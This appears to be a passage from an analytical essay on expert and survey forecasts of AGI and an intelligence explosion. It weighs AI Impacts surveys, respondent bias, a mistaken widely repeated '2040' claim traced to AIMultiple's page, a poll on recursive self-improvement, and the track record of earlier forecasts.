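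AI Impacts' respondents, by contrast, assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, so a forecaster should compare their date with a forecast that assumes no pause, such as the AI Futures Project's dates from November 2026.

Old answers also need adjusting, because the researchers who gave 2042 in December 2024 had not seen the fast progress of the following two years. If they expected the earlier pace to continue, and the pace since October 2025 has been 1.4 times as fast, the remaining 16 years would take less than 12 and the date would move to about 2037. With METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic, it would move to 2034. But nobody asked the respondents what pace they expected, so the right correction may be smaller.

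The members of the 2026 panel had seen much of the recent progress and still gave later dates than the researchers did in 2024, which is a reason not to rely on this adjustment. The definition may explain part of the difference, since it counts AGI as having arrived only once most of the panel is convinced that it exists. The rest must come from differences between the two groups of people.

### Who answers

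In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and North Americans in 74. A change in who replies could therefore move the result by a decade even if no one's views changed. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias from traits such as nationality less likely, but people with strong views on AI's future may still have been more likely to reply. The response rate has also halved since 2016.

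The AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents the researchers closest to the newest systems. AI Impacts takes its addresses from venues where AI companies now publish less, and the survey's authors think company staff are underrepresented as a result. Those staff might well give earlier dates. In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and at universities including Stanford and Princeton. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers.

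Company leaders give the earliest dates. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. In October he told The Wall Street Journal that he expected it within two to three years. Like Jack Clark, these leaders have inside information and a financial interest, and Dilmegani expects the financial interest to make them more optimistic.

Forecasters must also choose how to combine thousands of answers. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, so 2047 is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. According to AI Impacts, individuals disagreed a great deal. Tom Adamczewski has since reworked the 2023 data, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces the code he released, which forecasters can use to try other ways of combining the answers.

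### The claim that surveys point to 2040

Many articles report that experts expect the singularity around 2040. Much of this coverage is based on a periodically updated web page of predictions collected by Cem Dilmegani, an analyst at the technology research firm AIMultiple.

AIMultiple's page has long treated AGI and the singularity as one event. The 2024 version, *When will singularity happen?*, describes five surveys as estimates of when the singularity would happen, but one of them, AI Impacts' 2022 survey, asked about machines that can do every task. By May 2025 the page had grown to 8,590 predictions and was titled *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* In that version, Dilmegani described the singularity as "also called Artificial General Intelligence" and wrote that current surveys of AI researchers predicted AGI around 2040.

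The 2040 date seems to be a mistake. The page gives it as the result of the 2023 survey, but that survey's date was 2047. The only other survey on the page with a date as early as 2040 is Müller and Bostrom's, which was more than ten years old by then, too old to be called "current". The December 2024 survey's date of 2042 would have come close to supporting the claim, but AI Impacts had not yet published that survey.

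The large total also probably overstates how many people gave forecasts. It combines 5,288 survey participants, 3,290 participants in four Metaculus questions and 12 well-known individuals. Two of the Metaculus questions had about 1,500 participants each, and many people probably answered both and were counted twice. For Müller and Bostrom's survey, the page lists 550 participants, which is roughly the number of people invited.

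News outlets then spread the claim. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reports a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2061, and in the next sentence says that newer surveys point to an earlier date for the technological singularity. The blogger intuitivefred888 (2025) reposted a press article that quotes the 2040 date for AGI under the headline *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest*. The six-month figure probably comes from the boldest prediction in the collection, a singularity by 2026, which Dilmegani attributes to Dario Amodei.

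The November 2026 version corrects the 2023 survey's date to 2047 and no longer mentions 2040 in its summary. It now puts AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. That range can't come from its surveys, since it lists most of their forecasts as falling between 2047 and 2061, so it must rest on the prediction markets and the entrepreneurs' forecasts. It still calls its chart a timeline of the singularity.

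Writers can cite Müller and Bostrom's survey for 2040 if they give its age and say that it asked about AI that could do most human professions. Samotsvety's forecast of 2041 is much more recent, but it comes from eight people.

### What researchers say about an intelligence explosion

Few surveys cover the explosion itself, and those that do mostly cover whether it will happen or how fast, not when. Müller and Bostrom asked how soon superintelligence would follow AI that could carry out most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30.

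AI Impacts asks survey respondents about the feedback argument for an intelligence explosion, in a version where technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The share who thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly right was about half in 2016, 54% in 2022 and slightly more than half in 2023. Opinion on the argument barely moved while the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence came 14 years closer.

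In the same 2022 survey, the median chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence was only 60%. This is hard to reconcile with about an even chance of progress becoming ten times faster within five years. Those cases should account for most of the 60%, which leaves very little for slower development to add over the following 25 years. AI Impacts gave each person only a random selection of the questions, and I suspect few respondents had worked out how their views on speed fitted together.

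Cybernews, an online publication, asked 103 researchers more directly about dates in an October 2026 poll, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. 26% said AI was already capable of recursive self-improvement, and another 21% expected it within two years. A further 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years, and 3% said never. The poll defined recursive self-improvement as AI helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with less human involvement. This definition includes much weaker feedback than an intelligence explosion needs, so a researcher could answer "already" without expecting an explosion.

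The same poll shows that researchers' views on how AGI will be built are a poor guide to when they expect it. Just over half thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. So at least 18% held both views, and presumably expected the breakthrough soon.

Most of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 expected AI agents to get better at coding and mathematics, then to move from assisting developers to doing the development themselves. They accepted that AI might go on to improve itself recursively, but disagreed about the timing and about what would follow. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to reserve the most capable research systems increasingly for their own use. If those seventeen are right, surveys of outside academics will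 become less informative as an intelligence explosion gets closer.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known failed forecasts gave dates that were too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In the early 1980s Japan's Fifth Generation project planned to have computers holding casual conversations within ten years, but that took about forty. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists unnecessary within five or ten years, but Dilmegani notes that hospitals still need thousands of them.

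However, this list can't show that forecasters usually predict AGI too early. By most definitions AGI has not arrived, so every predicted date that has passed was too early, and no forecast can yet be shown to be too late. Someone who predicted in 1990 that AGI would arrive in 2100 may turn out to be more wrong than Simon, but nobody can add that person to the list yet. Vinge's 1993 forecast is one of the few old ones that could still be right. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

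Forecasts of smaller milestones are a fairer test because they can turn out too early or too late. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2016 expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing school essays by 2026 and driving trucks by 2027. Language models were writing competent school essays by 2023, about three years sooner than forecast. Driverless trucks were running only on selected routes in 2026, so the 2027 forecast looks about right or somewhat optimistic.

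AI's progress in mathematics surprised forecasters more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median date for AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among superforecasters. Google DeepMind's Gemini reached that standard in 2025, solving five of the six problems. Superforecasters had given this a 2% chance by 2025, and experts had given it 9%.

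The Institute has since found signs of the same error in its current panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The Institute's superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions about politics and economics. Assuming that little will change often works well for such questions, but it works badly for a quantity that grows severalfold each year.

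So far, experts' forecasts have tended to be too late for mental tasks that are easy to check and too early for whole jobs. In AI research, coding and small experiments resemble the tasks AI could do sooner than experts expected, while choosing a research direction is more like the parts of a radiologist's work that kept radiologists employed. Forecasters therefore have more reason to move a survey's date earlier for an automated coder than for fully automated research.

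Kokotajlo's dates moved in both directions, but the dates in AI Impacts' surveys have moved earlier every time, which suggests bias. Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, although only eight years had passed. Sarma and colleagues describe an even larger shift on Metaculus, from about 50 years to five. A forecaster might expect the next survey's date to be earlier too, and so adopt an earlier date now.

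A correction of a few years would be reasonable, but the pattern is not reliable enough to support a large one. Three of AI Impacts' four surveys came after ChatGPT's release or shortly before it, and most of the change followed that single surprise. Metaculus forecasts, however, have moved later. The May 2025 version of Dilmegani's page gives 2026 and 2030 for the two questions whose medians were 2028 and 2033 in August 2026. It labels the 2026 and 2030 forecasts as dating from 2020, apparently because the questions opened that year.

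A median is most trustworthy when people make independent errors, which then cancel out. AI forecasters see the same news and products, so they tend to be surprised together. Sarma and colleagues add that too few AGI forecasts have resolved to measure the forecasters' calibration. A forecaster who gives the surveys some weight should therefore use their whole spread. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 but also a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, so ordinary AI researchers already took the late 2020s seriously as a possible date.
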